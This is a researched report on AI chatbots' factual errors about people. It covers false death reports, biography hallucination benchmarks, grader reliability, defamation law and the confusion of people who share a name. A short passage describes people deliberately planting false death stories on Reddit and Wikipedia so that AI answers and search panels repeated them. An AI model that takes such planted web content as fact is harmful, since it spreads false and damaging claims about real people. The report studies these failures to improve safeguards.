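In *Death by AI* (July 2025), the American humorist Dave Barry wrote that he learned of his own death "the way everybody finds out everything: from Google". An AI-generated answer gave the date as November 20, 2024. PPC Land's *Google AI incorrectly declares journalist Dave Barry dead* attributes the error to confusing him with another Dave Barry, a political activist from Dorchester, in Boston, who died in 2016. If that is right, the date was wrong for the activist too, and comparing it with his obituary would have exposed the mistake. So would a search for anything the humorist had published since November 2024.

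Barry reported the error. Google's software then removed correct details about his career, kept the death and identified him as the activist. Later versions described him as alive, then dead, then alive again. TidBITS's *What Happened to Dave Barry?* put the question to five other AI products, including ChatGPT, Claude and Google's own Gemini, and none had trouble with it. On a similar question, they took 3 to 15 seconds to start answering, compared with 0.19 seconds for Google's search. The article speculates that Google was giving up accuracy for speed, and checking whether someone is alive does take time.

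This problem is older than chatbots. In 2017 Google combined a photograph of Rachel Abrams, a New York Times reporter, with the Wikipedia entry of a better-known writer of the same name who had died in 2013, according to The Loop's *Google thinks I'm dead* (2017). The reporter's later articles in the Times would have shown that she was alive. Amy Wilentz recounts in *Google Killed Me* that her Wikipedia entry began with her father and included the date he died, which Google presented as the date of her own death. Anyone could have caught this mistake without a phone call, because the cited page had the right answer.

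In the two most recent cases, people planted the false death deliberately. In June 2026, DuckDuckGo's AI answers stated that President Trump had died of rabies caught from Vice President Vance, who had supposedly died of it too. Members of a Reddit forum had been posting such stories to mislead AI models, according to *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died* (Dellinger, 2026). On August 12, somebody edited Wikipedia to say that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had died that day, and a Google search panel displayed the false date. No major outlet had reported the death, as McNeal (2026) pointed out in *Google Search corrects results after prematurely declaring OpenAI CEO Sam Altman dead*. The panel was not a chatbot answer, but a chatbot that searched the web could have retrieved the same page.

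The lack of news coverage should have been enough to hold back both claims. Dozens of newsrooms would report the death of a president or of OpenAI's chief executive within minutes, so an hour without such reports is strong evidence that the person is alive. This inference doesn't work for a private person, whose death may never make the news.

### How often newspapers get people wrong

Newspapers' other reporting doesn't meet the standard of a good obituary desk. In 1936 Mitchell Charnley clipped 1,000 articles from three local papers and asked the people cited in them to look for errors. Later researchers have followed this method, as Porlezza explains in a study of Swiss and Italian newspapers.

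The largest American survey of this kind is Scott Maier's *Accuracy Matters* (2005), which covered 14 newspapers. People cited in the 3,287 stories found errors in 61% of them, up from 55% and 47% in surveys from 1999 and 1980, according to figures compiled by Jonathan Stray. The 61% includes subjective complaints, such as misleading emphasis. Porlezza and Russ-Mohl note that the people cited found factual errors in nearly half the stories.

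Maier then examined corrections at ten daily newspapers, using questionnaires that researchers had mailed to 400 news sources in each market, according to Newswatch's *New revelation* (2007). About half of the stories contained an error. Slate reported that the papers had corrected 23 of the flawed stories, or less than 2%. Of the people cited, 130 had asked for a correction, and those requests led to four corrections.

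Most of these errors were fairly minor. Poynter (2012) reported a comparison of American and Swiss newspapers in which misquotations and inaccurate headlines were the most common factual errors, and wrong ages and addresses were the rarest. People cited in a story are good judges of whether their own names and ages are right, but they may call an accurate quotation an error because they dislike it. The American figures are about 20 years old, and none of these surveys separately measured false accusations or false reports of death.

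Maier counted a story as flawed if it contained a single error, whereas many tests of language models count individual claims, so comparing his 61% with a chatbot's error rate can't show that chatbots are more accurate. The stories he checked averaged 1.36 errors each. If a typical story made 30 checkable claims, a number chosen only for illustration, about 4.5% of the claims would be wrong. Still, a developer shouldn't treat ordinary newspaper accuracy as the confirmation standard. Newsrooms save their strictest checks for the few facts that would be worst to get wrong, and a developer could do the same.

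### What a model can copy

A language model can rely on a confirmation that someone else obtained. If a newspaper reports that a woman's brother confirmed her death, the model should cite both the brother and the newspaper instead of just stating that she died. The user can then judge the evidence, and the developer can have a program check that the article contains the sentence reporting the brother's confirmation. A link alone is not enough, because the linked source may not support the claim. According to Petrova (2026), in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google’s AI search summaries*, one in nine claims in Google's AI Overviews lacks support in the sources they cite.

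Reports of a death that don't say who confirmed it deserve less trust, however many there are. Marketplace's *Why are fake obituaries cluttering Google* describes sites that publish apparently AI-written obituaries in bulk, some under invented authors. A model should check whether a report names a family member, hospital, funeral home or official spokesperson who confirmed the death.

Checking dates is also easy to automate. Before a model states that somebody has died, software can search for articles, performances or court appearances after the supposed date of death. It has to discount posthumous books and films, which don't show that the person was still alive. The software can also hold the claim back until the search finds someone who confirms the death, much as an editor holds an advance obituary.

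A model can't easily replace the phone call. Software can dial a number and speak, but a user expects an answer within seconds, and a bereaved family may not pick up for hours. A newspaper calls once and prints the answer for all its readers, but if a chatbot called each time a user asked, a famous person's family would get thousands of calls. An AI company could instead set up its own obituary desk, with staff who make one call and share the result with every user.

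About 150,000 people die every day, and the Times has room for obituaries of three or four of them, Roberts told WWNO. So if a former patient asks a model whether Maren Oldcastle has died, the best available evidence may be a funeral home's notice that matches her full name, town and profession. If the model finds no such notice, it can truthfully answer that it found no report of her death. It should not add that she is alive, because nobody has confirmed that either.

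## Error rates: how often models are wrong about people

Every check a developer adds takes time or blocks some true answers, so the right standard depends partly on how often models are wrong about people. Researchers usually measure this with biographies, which contain many small, checkable facts. In 2023, more than half of the claims in one OpenAI model's biographies failed a check against Wikipedia. Two years later, OpenAI measured an error rate of 1% for its best models when they could search the web. Neither test covered people as obscure as Maren Oldcastle, and both gave a wrong birth year the same weight as an invented conviction.

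### Scoring a biography claim by claim

A long answer about a person usually mixes true and false statements, so grading the whole answer as right or wrong gives little information. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) split each biography into single claims and graded them separately. Grading whole sentences would still have been too coarse, because ChatGPT's sentences averaged 4.4 claims each and 40% of them mixed supported claims with unsupported ones.

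The researchers picked 183 people with Wikipedia pages and asked each model for "a bio" of each person. They set aside the replies in which the model declined to answer. Freelance annotators then broke every biography into short statements that each held one piece of information. A second group of annotators compared each statement with the English Wikipedia and labelled it supported, not supported or irrelevant. The score of one biography is

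supported claims ÷ all claims,

and a model's FActScore is the average over all the biographies it wrote.

Suppose Oldcastle did have a Wikipedia article, and a chatbot wrote this about her: "Maren Oldcastle is a physiotherapist, born in 1981. She trained at the state university and opened her own practice in 2010. She has written a book about back pain and teaches an evening class. The licensing board once suspended her." The article gives her birth year as 1982 and mentions no suspension.

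| Sentence | Claims | Supported |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | She is a physiotherapist; her birth year is 1981 | 1 of 2 |
| 2 | She trained at the state university; she opened her own practice; she opened it in 2010 | 3 of 3 |
| 3 | She has written a book; it is about back pain; she teaches a class; the class is in the evening | 4 of 4 |
| 4 | The licensing board suspended her | 0 of 1 |

Eight of the ten claims have support, so the biography scores 80%. If the developer fixes the birth year but leaves the suspension in, the score rises to 90%. If the developer removes the suspension but leaves the wrong year, eight of the remaining nine claims have support and the score is 89%. The first fix scores slightly higher, although only the second would matter much to Oldcastle.

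Min and colleagues stated this equal weighting as an assumption of their method, and *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the test, keeps the same weighting. Annotators mostly used the "irrelevant" label for a claim that depended on an earlier false one, such as the length of a suspension that never happened. Such claims receive no credit, so a detailed fabrication lowers the score more than one without details.

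Like Wikipedia's rule, the score measures whether a claim is supported rather than whether it is true, so a chatbot loses credit for a true claim that the article doesn't mention. The score also doesn't penalize omissions. A chatbot that wrote only "Maren Oldcastle is a physiotherapist" would get 100%, and one that declined to discuss people who are difficult to write about would lose no points.

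### Results from 2023 and PersonQA

InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, scored 42.5%. ChatGPT scored 58.3% but declined 14% of the requests, which presumably raised its score. PerplexityAI, which searched the web, scored 71.5%, even though copying from the right Wikipedia page would have earned it a perfect score. Min and colleagues found that 36.0% of PerplexityAI's supported sentences carried a citation, compared with 37.6% of its unsupported ones, so citations did not indicate accuracy. These figures are out of date because developers have long since replaced all three systems.

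Many of the errors were small. The researchers examined 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported claims and found, for example, that it had changed a baseball player's "Pitcher of the Week" award to "Pitcher of the Year". Five of the 30 were opinions rather than facts, and three were annotator mistakes. None of the examples they printed was an accusation.

Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so the researchers also built an automatic version. For each claim, software retrieved passages from Wikipedia and asked a language model whether the claim was true. The best variants came within two percentage points of the score from human checking. That is close enough for ranking models, but a program can match the average score while mislabelling many individual claims, because the false claims it accepts offset the true claims it rejects.

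PersonQA, an OpenAI test, asks models short factual questions about people instead of having them write biographies. In April 2025, OpenAI's o3 model hallucinated 33% of the time on this test, about twice as often as its predecessor o1, according to Candid.Technology's *OpenAI report claims its latest models hallucinate more*. The newer model made more claims overall, so it gave more correct answers and more false ones.

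Error rates on biographies and question tests are hard to compare because the model chooses which facts go into a biography, while someone else chooses what a question test covers. A model writing a biography can stick to the facts it is most likely to get right, such as nationality and profession. A patient who asks "Has Maren Oldcastle ever been in trouble with the board?" also chooses the fact for the model, so a good biography score may overstate the model's accuracy in that conversation.

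### OpenAI's biography results from 2025

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025), the safety document published with that model, includes results on biographies of notable people from the FActScore list. OpenAI changed the grading by having o3 list the claims in each biography, look them up on the web in batches of ten, and mark each one true, false or unsure. The table gives the share of wrong claims when the model being tested could browse the web and when it could not.

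| Model | With browsing | Without browsing |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 1.0% | 3.7% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 1.0% | 3.7% |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 2.1% | 7.8% |
| gpt-5-main | no figure | 6.9% |
| GPT-4o | no figure | 5.6% |
| o3 | 5.7% | 24.2% |
| o4-mini | 5.1% | 37.7% |

The "thinking" models reason at length before they answer, as did o3 and o4-mini, which they replaced. The faster gpt-5-main replaced GPT-4o. Browsing cut the error rate of every model that OpenAI tested with and without it, by a factor of nearly four for gpt-5-thinking and more than seven for o4-mini. Without browsing, the older GPT-4o made fewer errors than gpt-5-main and far fewer than o3. o3 may have done worse because it made more claims, as it did on PersonQA, and the additional claims were less likely to be correct.

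Every model also had a higher error rate on biographies than on OpenAI's questions about concepts or specific objects. For gpt-5-thinking without browsing, the rate was 3.7% on biographies and 1.1% on concepts.

The 1% error rate with browsing is impressive, but it was measured under favourable conditions. Everyone on the original FActScore list has a Wikipedia page, so a model that can search may only need to find the page and paraphrase it. The list also includes dead people, such as the actor Chadwick Boseman, who died in 2020. Accuracy falls steeply for less famous people, and Oldcastle has no Wikipedia page.

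### How far to trust the graders

When errors are rare, the grader's own mistakes can greatly distort the measured error rate. Suppose 10 of 1,000 claims are wrong. A grader that catches all 10 but also rejects 1% of the correct claims will report about 20 errors, twice the true number.

OpenAI checked a similar automatic grader, which it used on ordinary ChatGPT conversations, against human judgments. The grader and the people agreed on whether a claim was factual only 75% of the time. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people. That makes the grader useful for comparing two models, but when it measures an error rate of 1.0%, the true rate could still be 0.5% or 2%.

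A small audit from September 2026 shows that an automated grader can be far off. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) had the model DeepSeek Flash make five claims about each of 20 people from the FActScore list. A second model compared the claims with the subjects' Wikipedia articles and marked 20 of the 100 as contradicted. The researchers checked those 20 by hand and overturned 15. Their final count was 83 supported claims, five contradicted ones and 12 that the articles could not settle.

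Five errors among 88 decidable claims is 5.7%, but with so few claims the true rate could easily be from about 2% to 13%. The researchers also reviewed only the claims that the grader marked as contradicted, so any errors it marked as supported were never corrected. This matters because Min and colleagues found the opposite bias when ChatGPT was the grader, and most of its mistakes were unsupported claims marked as supported.

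Invented accusations are especially hard to grade. Nobody had reason to write a web page denying that the licensing board suspended Oldcastle, so a grader that must choose between true, false and unsure may reasonably choose unsure. Under the original FActScore rules, a grader would have marked the same claim unsupported.

### From claims to whole biographies

A person harmed by one sentence gets little comfort from the accuracy of the other 29. If each claim is wrong with probability *p*, independently of the rest, then a biography with *n* claims contains at least one error with probability

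1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The biographies that people graded for FActScore averaged between 26 and 41 claims, depending on the model, so 30 is a reasonable round number. If 1% of claims are wrong, the chance that all 30 are right is 0.99³⁰, or 74%, so 26% of biographies contain at least one error. At an error rate of 4%, close to that of gpt-5-thinking without browsing, 71% of biographies do.

Longer answers are also more likely to contain an error. GPT-4's biographies averaged 61 claims in Min and colleagues' automatic test. If each claim had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, 46% of biographies that long would contain an error, compared with about 10% of answers with ten claims. A developer can therefore reduce the number of faulty answers by making all answers shorter, without improving the model's knowledge.

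The formula assumes that errors are scattered at random, but they aren't. At an error rate of 1%, one hundred biographies of 30 claims each contain 30 wrong claims in total. Those could be spread across 30 biographies or all be in one, so the share of biographies with an error could be anywhere from 1% to 30%. The formula's 26% is near the top of this range.

Confusing two people can put several errors in one answer, so fewer answers contain errors than the error rate per claim would imply if errors were independent. A chatbot that confuses the physiotherapist with the other Maren Oldcastle may get her university, age, town and criminal record wrong at once. One error can also lead to others. After falsely writing that the board suspended her, a model may invent a date, a reason and an appeal. Min and colleagues found that claims near the end of a biography were much less accurate than those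 near the beginning. They thought this was partly because early errors carry over, and partly because models start with the best-known facts.

Error rates also differ from person to person. Suppose a model gets 0.2% of claims wrong for 95 people out of 100, and 16.2% wrong for the other five. The average is still 1%, but only about 10 or 11 of the 100 biographies contain an error, almost certainly including all five in the second group. So 26% is probably too high an estimate of how many people a model gets wrong at a 1% average error rate. The average also badly understates the error rate for the people it gets wrong most often.

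### Everyday conversations and hard prompts

The biography test covers only one kind of request. OpenAI also graded answers to prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations in 2025, on all subjects and with browsing enabled. gpt-5-thinking got 4.5% of its claims wrong, and 4.8% of its responses contained at least one major error. For GPT-4o, the figures were 12.9% and 20.6%. These are the closest figures to error rates in everyday use, but OpenAI gave no separate figure for questions about people.

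Responses from gpt-5-thinking contained 7.2 correct claims on average, which implies about 34 wrong claims per 100 responses. Only about five of those 100 responses had a major error, so either most of the wrong claims were minor or the major ones were concentrated in a few responses. A major error here could be a wrong medicine dose, so it does not necessarily damage anyone's reputation.

Error rates depend heavily on how the developer runs the test. In August 2025, OpenAI reported that 4.5% of GPT-5 Thinking's claims were wrong. According to the news site Aigazine, OpenAI's system card for the later GPT-5.2 put the rate for a model of the same name at 1.1%, about a quarter of the earlier figure. But the share of responses with a major error was 7.3%, about 50% higher than before. OpenAI must have changed the prompts, the grader or the model itself. GPT-5.2's own figures were 0.8% of claims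 and 5.8% of responses. A reader who compared 0.8% with the earlier 4.5% would overestimate the progress several times over.

OpenAI tested its models on harder prompts in 2026. Its *GPT-5.6* (2026), published in August, used three sets: prompts from ChatGPT conversations that rely heavily on facts, prompts from conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an older model, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. GPT-5.6 Sol, the larger of two new models, made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on all three sets. The smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna, made over 60% fewer on the medical, legal and financial questions but only about 30% fewer on the other two sets.

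OpenAI warned that the results do not show how often ChatGPT is wrong in ordinary use, because the company chose prompts that models are likely to get wrong. If a model got 20% of such prompts wrong, and they made up one in 500 conversations, those errors would add only 0.04 percentage points to its everyday error rate.

Testing on past failures can also distort the comparison between two models. Suppose each is wrong on 1% of questions, but on different ones. If a tester collects the questions that users flagged for the older model, the newer one will answer nearly all of them correctly and look far better, though the two are equally accurate overall. The improvement on flagged conversations is therefore weak evidence by itself, but Sol's similar gains on the other two sets make it more believable.

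For its next main model, OpenAI published results only on flagged conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) measures whether the new model makes any error in the conversation and whether it repeats the particular error that the user flagged. Astra did substantially better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the first measure and was significantly less likely to repeat the flagged error. The second measure would be useful in disputes like James Keene's, where the issue is whether a product repeats a false claim after somebody has reported it. The hallucination section of OpenAI's October update, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), also covers only flagged cases.

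None of these three documents includes a biography test in its hallucination results, so the table of 2025 models remains the best published guide to OpenAI's accuracy on people. Current models are probably more accurate about famous people than the models in that table, but nobody can tell from the published results by how much.

### Answers based on search

Because most chatbots can now search the web, tests of search-based answers may better reflect what users see. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested six chatbots on 150 questions a day about emerging news for 14 days. They answered 88.1% correctly on average, or 91.9% excluding the weakest, GPT-4o mini. Gemini 3 Flash did best, with one error in about 22 questions, while GPT-5 made one in about seven. In 2022, the best search-based systems answered only about 60% correctly on a comparable test.

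GPT-5's error rate on breaking news is far higher than the 1% OpenAI found for gpt-5-thinking on biographies. The two tests cover different subjects, one counts errors by answer and the other by claim, and they may not have used the same version of GPT-5. Still, breaking news is closer to the situation where a false statement does the most damage. When police have just arrested someone, or prosecutors have just dropped a charge, the web has only a few hurried reports and no settled encyclopedia article.

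Another risk, according to the study, is that users may trust a system that is right 95% of the time in a way they would not trust one that is right 70% of the time. A user who has checked 20 answers and found them all correct will probably stop checking.

Search helps much less with specialised questions. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested models in long conversations on legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming. On the first three subjects, grading software checked claims against the full text of the cited sources, and counted a claim as hallucinated if its source didn't exist or didn't support it. The strongest set-up, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, hallucinated about 30% of its claims, compared with about 60% without search. Models hallucinated more in later turns because they built on their earlier mistakes.

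The test contains no questions about private individuals, and two newer generations of models have appeared since. But it does suggest why the 1% figure may not carry over to a niche subject like Oldcastle, a local physiotherapist. Fan and colleagues deliberately included niche material, and they argued that older tests had become too easy because their topics are so well documented on the web.

### Looking for damaging errors

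In one widely reported case, ChatGPT falsely stated that a Norwegian man had killed two of his sons and received a 21-year prison sentence. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), a study of how companies and authorities respond to AI failures, includes this case. A FActScore-style test might count the murders, the conviction and the length of the sentence as three claims. If the other 27 claims in a 30-claim biography were correct, the biography would score 90%, far above any average score from 2023.

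Incident databases can't show how often models are wrong about people, because they record only cases that reached the press or a regulator, and nobody knows how many correct answers about people the same models gave. They also miss cases where the person never learned what a chatbot had told someone else about them.

The closest thing to a direct test appears in *Apertus 1.5* (October 2026), which covers an open language model from Switzerland. Before release, the developers tested the model for "private person defamation." They used a two-stage prompt to see whether it would treat a nonexistent lawsuit as real. They also looked for biographies that correctly identified a private person but were wrong about their life.

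The model rejected the invented lawsuit almost every time, except in one language for which it had little training text. It usually declined to write the biographies. When it did write one, it added disclaimers or was too vague for a reader to connect the text with a real person. Results varied widely by language and name. The developers judged the model's results better than those of other commonly used open models and released it.

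This is the right kind of test because it separates accusations from other errors and uses private people. But the developers described the results only in words, and "almost every time" could mean one failure in 20 or one in 2,000, so the results can't be compared with the 1% for biographies.

We can't tell from the published error rates what proportion of wrong claims are false accusations, and the risk to people depends heavily on that proportion. A biography with 30 claims and an error rate of 1% contains 0.3 wrong claims on average. If one wrong claim in 300 is a false accusation, about one biography in 1,000 contains one, which happens to match the made-up rate used earlier to estimate 12,000 false accusations a week. If the proportion is one in 30, false accusations are ten times as common, and if it is one in 30,000, most people have little to worry about.

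Measuring the rate of false accusations would take a larger sample than biography tests have used. If one biography in 1,000 contained a false accusation, a test with 183 people would probably find none. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000, a tester would need about 3,000 biographies with no false accusations. Min and colleagues paid $4 per biography for human checking, so checking 3,000 would cost $12,000, a trivial amount for a company with over a billion users. Finding out what is true would be harder. A grader can check a governor's career against an encyclopedia, but to check a claim about Oldcastle it would have to search court and licensing records and confirm that each record was about her.

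## Public figures, private people and people who share a name

A test on 3,000 people like Maren Oldcastle would probably find more errors than a test on 3,000 senators, because little has been published about a local physiotherapist. American law gives private people more protection than senators for related reasons.

### Why the law separates them

The main statement of those reasons is *Gertz v. Robert Welch, Inc.*, a 1974 U.S. Supreme Court case about a Chicago lawyer whom a magazine had called a communist. The Court's first reason was that public figures are better able to defend themselves. Anyone can contradict a lie, but officials and celebrities usually have much better access to the media, so they have a more realistic chance of limiting the damage. The justices recognized that this remedy is limited even for the famous, remarking in a footnote that "the truth rarely catches up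 with a lie".

The Court put more weight on choice. People who run for office accept closer scrutiny, and most other public figures have sought prominence or joined a public controversy to influence it. The Court acknowledged that some had done neither, but it let the press assume that they had. It thought that people who become public figures through no action of their own must be "exceedingly rare". Private people have not accepted the risk of such scrutiny, so the Court considered them more vulnerable and more deserving of compensation.

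Three years earlier, some of the justices had wanted to require proof of actual malice whenever a story was of public interest, whoever it was about. The *Gertz* majority rejected this rule because it would have left private people in such stories with almost no remedy and required judges to decide which subjects were of public interest. The majority looked instead at the person's own part in the controversy. Elmer Gertz had published books and led civic groups, but none of the prospective jurors had heard of him and he had never discussed the case with the press, so the Court treated him as a private person.

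The argument about rebuttal is weaker for chatbots. A senator can answer a newspaper article at a press conference, but she can't answer a chatbot's reply that only one voter saw. She still has an indirect advantage over a private person, since newspapers report her denials and a model can retrieve them. The argument about choice applies equally to chatbots and newspapers.

### People known for one event

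In 1958 Ilya Wolston failed to appear before a grand jury investigating Soviet spying, pleaded guilty to contempt and received probation. Newspapers wrote about him from July 15 to August 14, according to a U.S. Supreme Court case file, and he then largely returned to private life. In 1974 a Reader's Digest book about the KGB listed him as a Soviet agent. He sued, and the lower courts ruled against him because they considered him a public figure.

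The Supreme Court disagreed in 1979. Justice William Rehnquist wrote that Wolston had not sought the attention, and that neither newsworthiness alone nor committing a crime turns a private person into a public figure, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Wolston v. Reader's Digest Association*. The Court warned that otherwise there would be an "open season" on anyone with a conviction. Two justices preferred the simpler reason that 16 years had made Wolston a private person again, whatever he had been in 1958.

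In a 2021 dissent, Justice Neil Gorsuch argued that the line between public and private figures no longer works well. He objected that social media can make people "famous" overnight and that the actual malice rule now leaves far more people without redress than anyone expected, Courthouse News reported. Tofel and Kutner (2022), in *A Response to Justice Gorsuch*, replied that he had both the facts and the law wrong, and that no credible evidence shows that the rule has degraded journalism. Even if they are right about journalism, a person who goes viral once may still struggle to get redress in court.

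*Gertz* and *Wolston* suggest how to treat people who become widely known through a single event. Suppose a teacher shouts at a school board meeting and millions of people watch the video. A court might treat her as a public figure in the dispute over the school, but a false claim that she stole from a charity has nothing to do with that dispute, so she should only have to prove negligence.

A language model does not distinguish between public figures and private people unless developers build that in. People known for one event may be private in law, yet a model may have just enough information about them to start generating false details.

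### Facts that appear once in the training text

A mathematical argument in OpenAI's paper on hallucination helps explain why models might err more about little-known people. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a base model (one that has only been pretrained) should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

The proof uses an estimate devised by Alan Turing. Statements about birthdays are drawn from the training text one at a time. If 20% of those drawn so far concern a person who has come up only once, then new people are still turning up often, and about 20% of the next statements will concern somebody who hasn't come up at all. If users ask about the same mix of people, about 20% of their questions will also concern somebody new. The model can't work out those birthdays, but it imitates text that states a date, so it states one too, and the date is nearly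 always wrong. The people who appear once are counted only to estimate how many others are missing, and the model may get their own birthdays right.

The exact result is

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*W* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*.

Here *N* is the number of training statements, *s* is the share of those statements about people who appear only once, and *W* is the number of possible wrong answers, which is 364 for a birthday. The last term, *δ*, measures miscalibration. Weather forecasters are well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when they forecast a 30% chance of rain, and pretraining tends to make a model well calibrated in a similar sense. If *s* is 20% and *N* is 100 million, the second term subtracts 0.5 percentage points and the third subtracts 1.5, which leaves a minimum error rate of about 18% for a well-calibrated model.

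The theorem assumes that each question has one correct answer, written in one way and chosen at random, so that no other fact gives a clue to it. It also assumes that the training text contains no errors and that users' questions follow the same mix as the text. OpenAI expects even higher error rates when the text contains errors or the questions follow a different mix. Birthdays fit the randomness assumption well, but a person's home town gives a clue to her university, so a model can guess the university better than chance.

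A model can avoid all errors by always answering "I don't know", and developers use later training to move it partway there. So the 20% figure is closer to the share of questions on which the model has no basis for answering and should abstain, and it isn't a forecast of a chatbot's error rate.

The result also doesn't explain invented accusations, though it accounts much better for wrong dates and universities. Whether the licensing board ever suspended Oldcastle is a question with only one wrong answer, so the term 2/*W* equals 2, or 200 percentage points, and the formula guarantees nothing. Answers to such questions aren't random either, since most physiotherapists have never been suspended and a model that always guessed "no" would usually be right.

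Kalai and Santosh Vempala had proved an earlier version, without prompts or "I don't know" answers, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). They suggested that public meeting notes contain many unremarkable facts that appear nowhere else. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) explains that their theory separates arbitrary facts, which a model can learn only by seeing them, from systematic facts, which follow from rules. Much of what a user might ask about a private person is arbitrary in this sense.

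Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the prediction on four small, old language models. They generated 10,000 fictional biographies with details such as birth date, college and employer, and varied the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data from 15.5% to 99.8%. The models hallucinated less when fewer facts appeared once. In an even simpler model trained on facts about films, the hallucination rate rose from about 0 to about 50% as that share rose from 0 to 100%. The direction matched the theory, but hallucination rates varied so much between models that Miao and Kearns advise against using the formula to predict exact rates.

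They also found that repeating 5% of the training examples ten times near the end of training cut one model's hallucinations by roughly 40%. But they measured this on text in which the model generated the names itself. When they gave it a name and asked for a fact, its accuracy hardly changed. The repetition seems to have made the model write more about people it had learned well, which doesn't help a patient who asks about Oldcastle.

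Retrieval helps more, because the model can read a fact it never learned. In the test on pairs of similar scientists, Hu and colleagues also gave the models both scientists' profiles. The highest error rate fell from 37% to 3.4%, and six of the eight model configurations made no errors. But those profiles were always about the right people and contained the deciding fact. A search for Oldcastle may not find the right person or the deciding fact. OpenAI warns that search does not fully solve the problem, because the usual tests still reward a model for guessing when the search finds nothing conclusive.

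### Accuracy by fame

To measure the effect of fame, Min and colleagues grouped the people in their biography test by how often each appeared in training text. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the most common group to 16% for the rarest. PerplexityAI, which searched the web, did better, but its score still fell by half between those groups. Earlier studies of short questions had found that models with retrieval did about equally well on common and rare subjects, so biographies may be harder because the model has to find many facts rather than one.

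Current models surely do better at both ends, but even the rarest people in the test had Wikipedia pages, unlike most private people.

Hu and colleagues found that all eight model configurations they tested made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous of the two. This is the reverse of what one might expect from a model that confuses two people. Errors were also less frequent when at least one of the pair was in the top 1% by fame, scored by the views, length and external links of their Wikipedia pages. The error rate fell from 10.9% to 5.1% for GPT-5.2, set to think at length, and from 38.4% to 27.8% for DeepSeek's non-reasoning model.

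A likely reason is that a model needs to know about the wrong person to rule that person out. Each question depended on one fact, and the researchers asked the models separately how it applied to each scientist. The models chose wrongly more often when they had missed the fact about the wrong scientist than about the right one. If this carries over to ordinary people, Oldcastle is at less risk from a famous namesake than from an obscure one with a criminal record. However, the test had only two candidates per question, all scientists with Wikipedia pages.

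### A researcher checks his own biography

Martin Monperrus, a software researcher at KTH in Stockholm, tested what language models say about him. For *MonperrusBench* (Monperrus, 2026), he sent 33 models the prompt "biography of Martin Monperrus" between April 2025 and February 2026 and counted the false statements in each reply. He used the developers' programming interfaces rather than their chatbot websites, so the models probably didn't search the web.

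| False statements in the biography | Number of models |
|---|---|
| 0 | 13 |
| 1 or 2 | 6 |
| 4 or 5 | 7 |
| 7 to 9 | 6 |
| 10 or more | 1 |

GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 were among the models that made no errors. Newer models were not always better. GPT-5.1 made two errors, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview made four, while the much older Gemini 2.0 Flash made none. Grok 4 made nine, and OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b made at least ten.

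Most of the invented details would fit a typical academic career. Models gave his birth year as 1978 instead of 1981 and listed jobs at universities where he never worked. They got the year, topic and supervisor of his doctorate wrong, and credited him with other people's software. Three models included a prestigious European research grant that he never received, and one added an interest in photography. None of the errors he reports accuses him of wrongdoing.

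Monperrus could catch mistakes that an outside grader would have missed, because no reference work records details such as whether he likes photography. He argues that because he isn't widely known, the test represents questions about average individuals. That seems too strong, since a researcher with many publications leaves far more text than a schoolteacher or physiotherapist. He also has no known namesakes, so the test can't show how often models confuse people who share a name.

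One reply per model about one person is a very small sample, and a difference of two errors could easily be chance. Counting errors also favours short replies. The shortest, from GPT-5 nano, contained no errors and was an eighth the length of the longest, from gpt-oss-20b. Another model answered that no widely recognised figure had that name, which Monperrus accepts as correct but unhelpful. A score of zero can therefore come from a detailed, accurate reply or from one that makes very few claims.

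He also tested whether a model could find the errors. Given his list of false statements, Gemini 3 Pro Preview found 87.5% of those that appeared in the biographies and raised very few false alarms. But the method can only find errors that are on the list, and someone who knows the truth has to write that list first.

### What identifies a person

Answers should be checked separately for conflation, because every fact in an answer can be true and well sourced but about someone else. The model may also show no sign of uncertainty. Hu and colleagues tested several ways of detecting wrong answers in a small open model. Methods that look for signs of uncertainty scored between 0.53 and 0.58, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A program that compared the answer with both scientists' full profiles scored 0.987.

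A name alone seldom identifies a private person. Suppose one American in 100,000, or about 3,400 people, has a particular full name. If one in 100 of them teaches, 34 are left. If one in 50 of those teachers lives in the right state, fewer than one person on average would match, so name, occupation and state would usually be enough. For a name ten times as common, about seven people would match, so the model would also need an age, a town or an employer. Relatives are even harder to tell apart, because a father and son can share a name, a town and a trade, and may differ only in age.

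Court reporters often print a defendant's age and home town to distinguish them from other people with the same name. Before a model attaches a conviction to Oldcastle, it should compare those details with what the user has said about her and with what her own website shows. If any detail clearly doesn't match, the model should drop the claim. If the report gives only a name, the model can't make the comparison and should leave the conviction out.

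A model can confuse people who have different names, as the Munich and Keene cases showed, so comparing names isn't enough. Articles about Keene also discuss the suspected killer he informed on, so the model has to check who did what, even in an article about the right case.

When several people fit a question, a model can ask which one the user means, but it doesn't need to ask every time. Most people who type "Michael Jordan" want the basketball player, and if the answer begins by identifying him, everyone else can see that it's about the wrong person. The model should ask if no one is clearly the most likely match, or if the answer would include a damaging claim about one of them. It should ask for a town or a profession, because "Do you mean the Maren Oldcastle who went to prison?" would make the user suspect the wrong person, which the question is meant to prevent.

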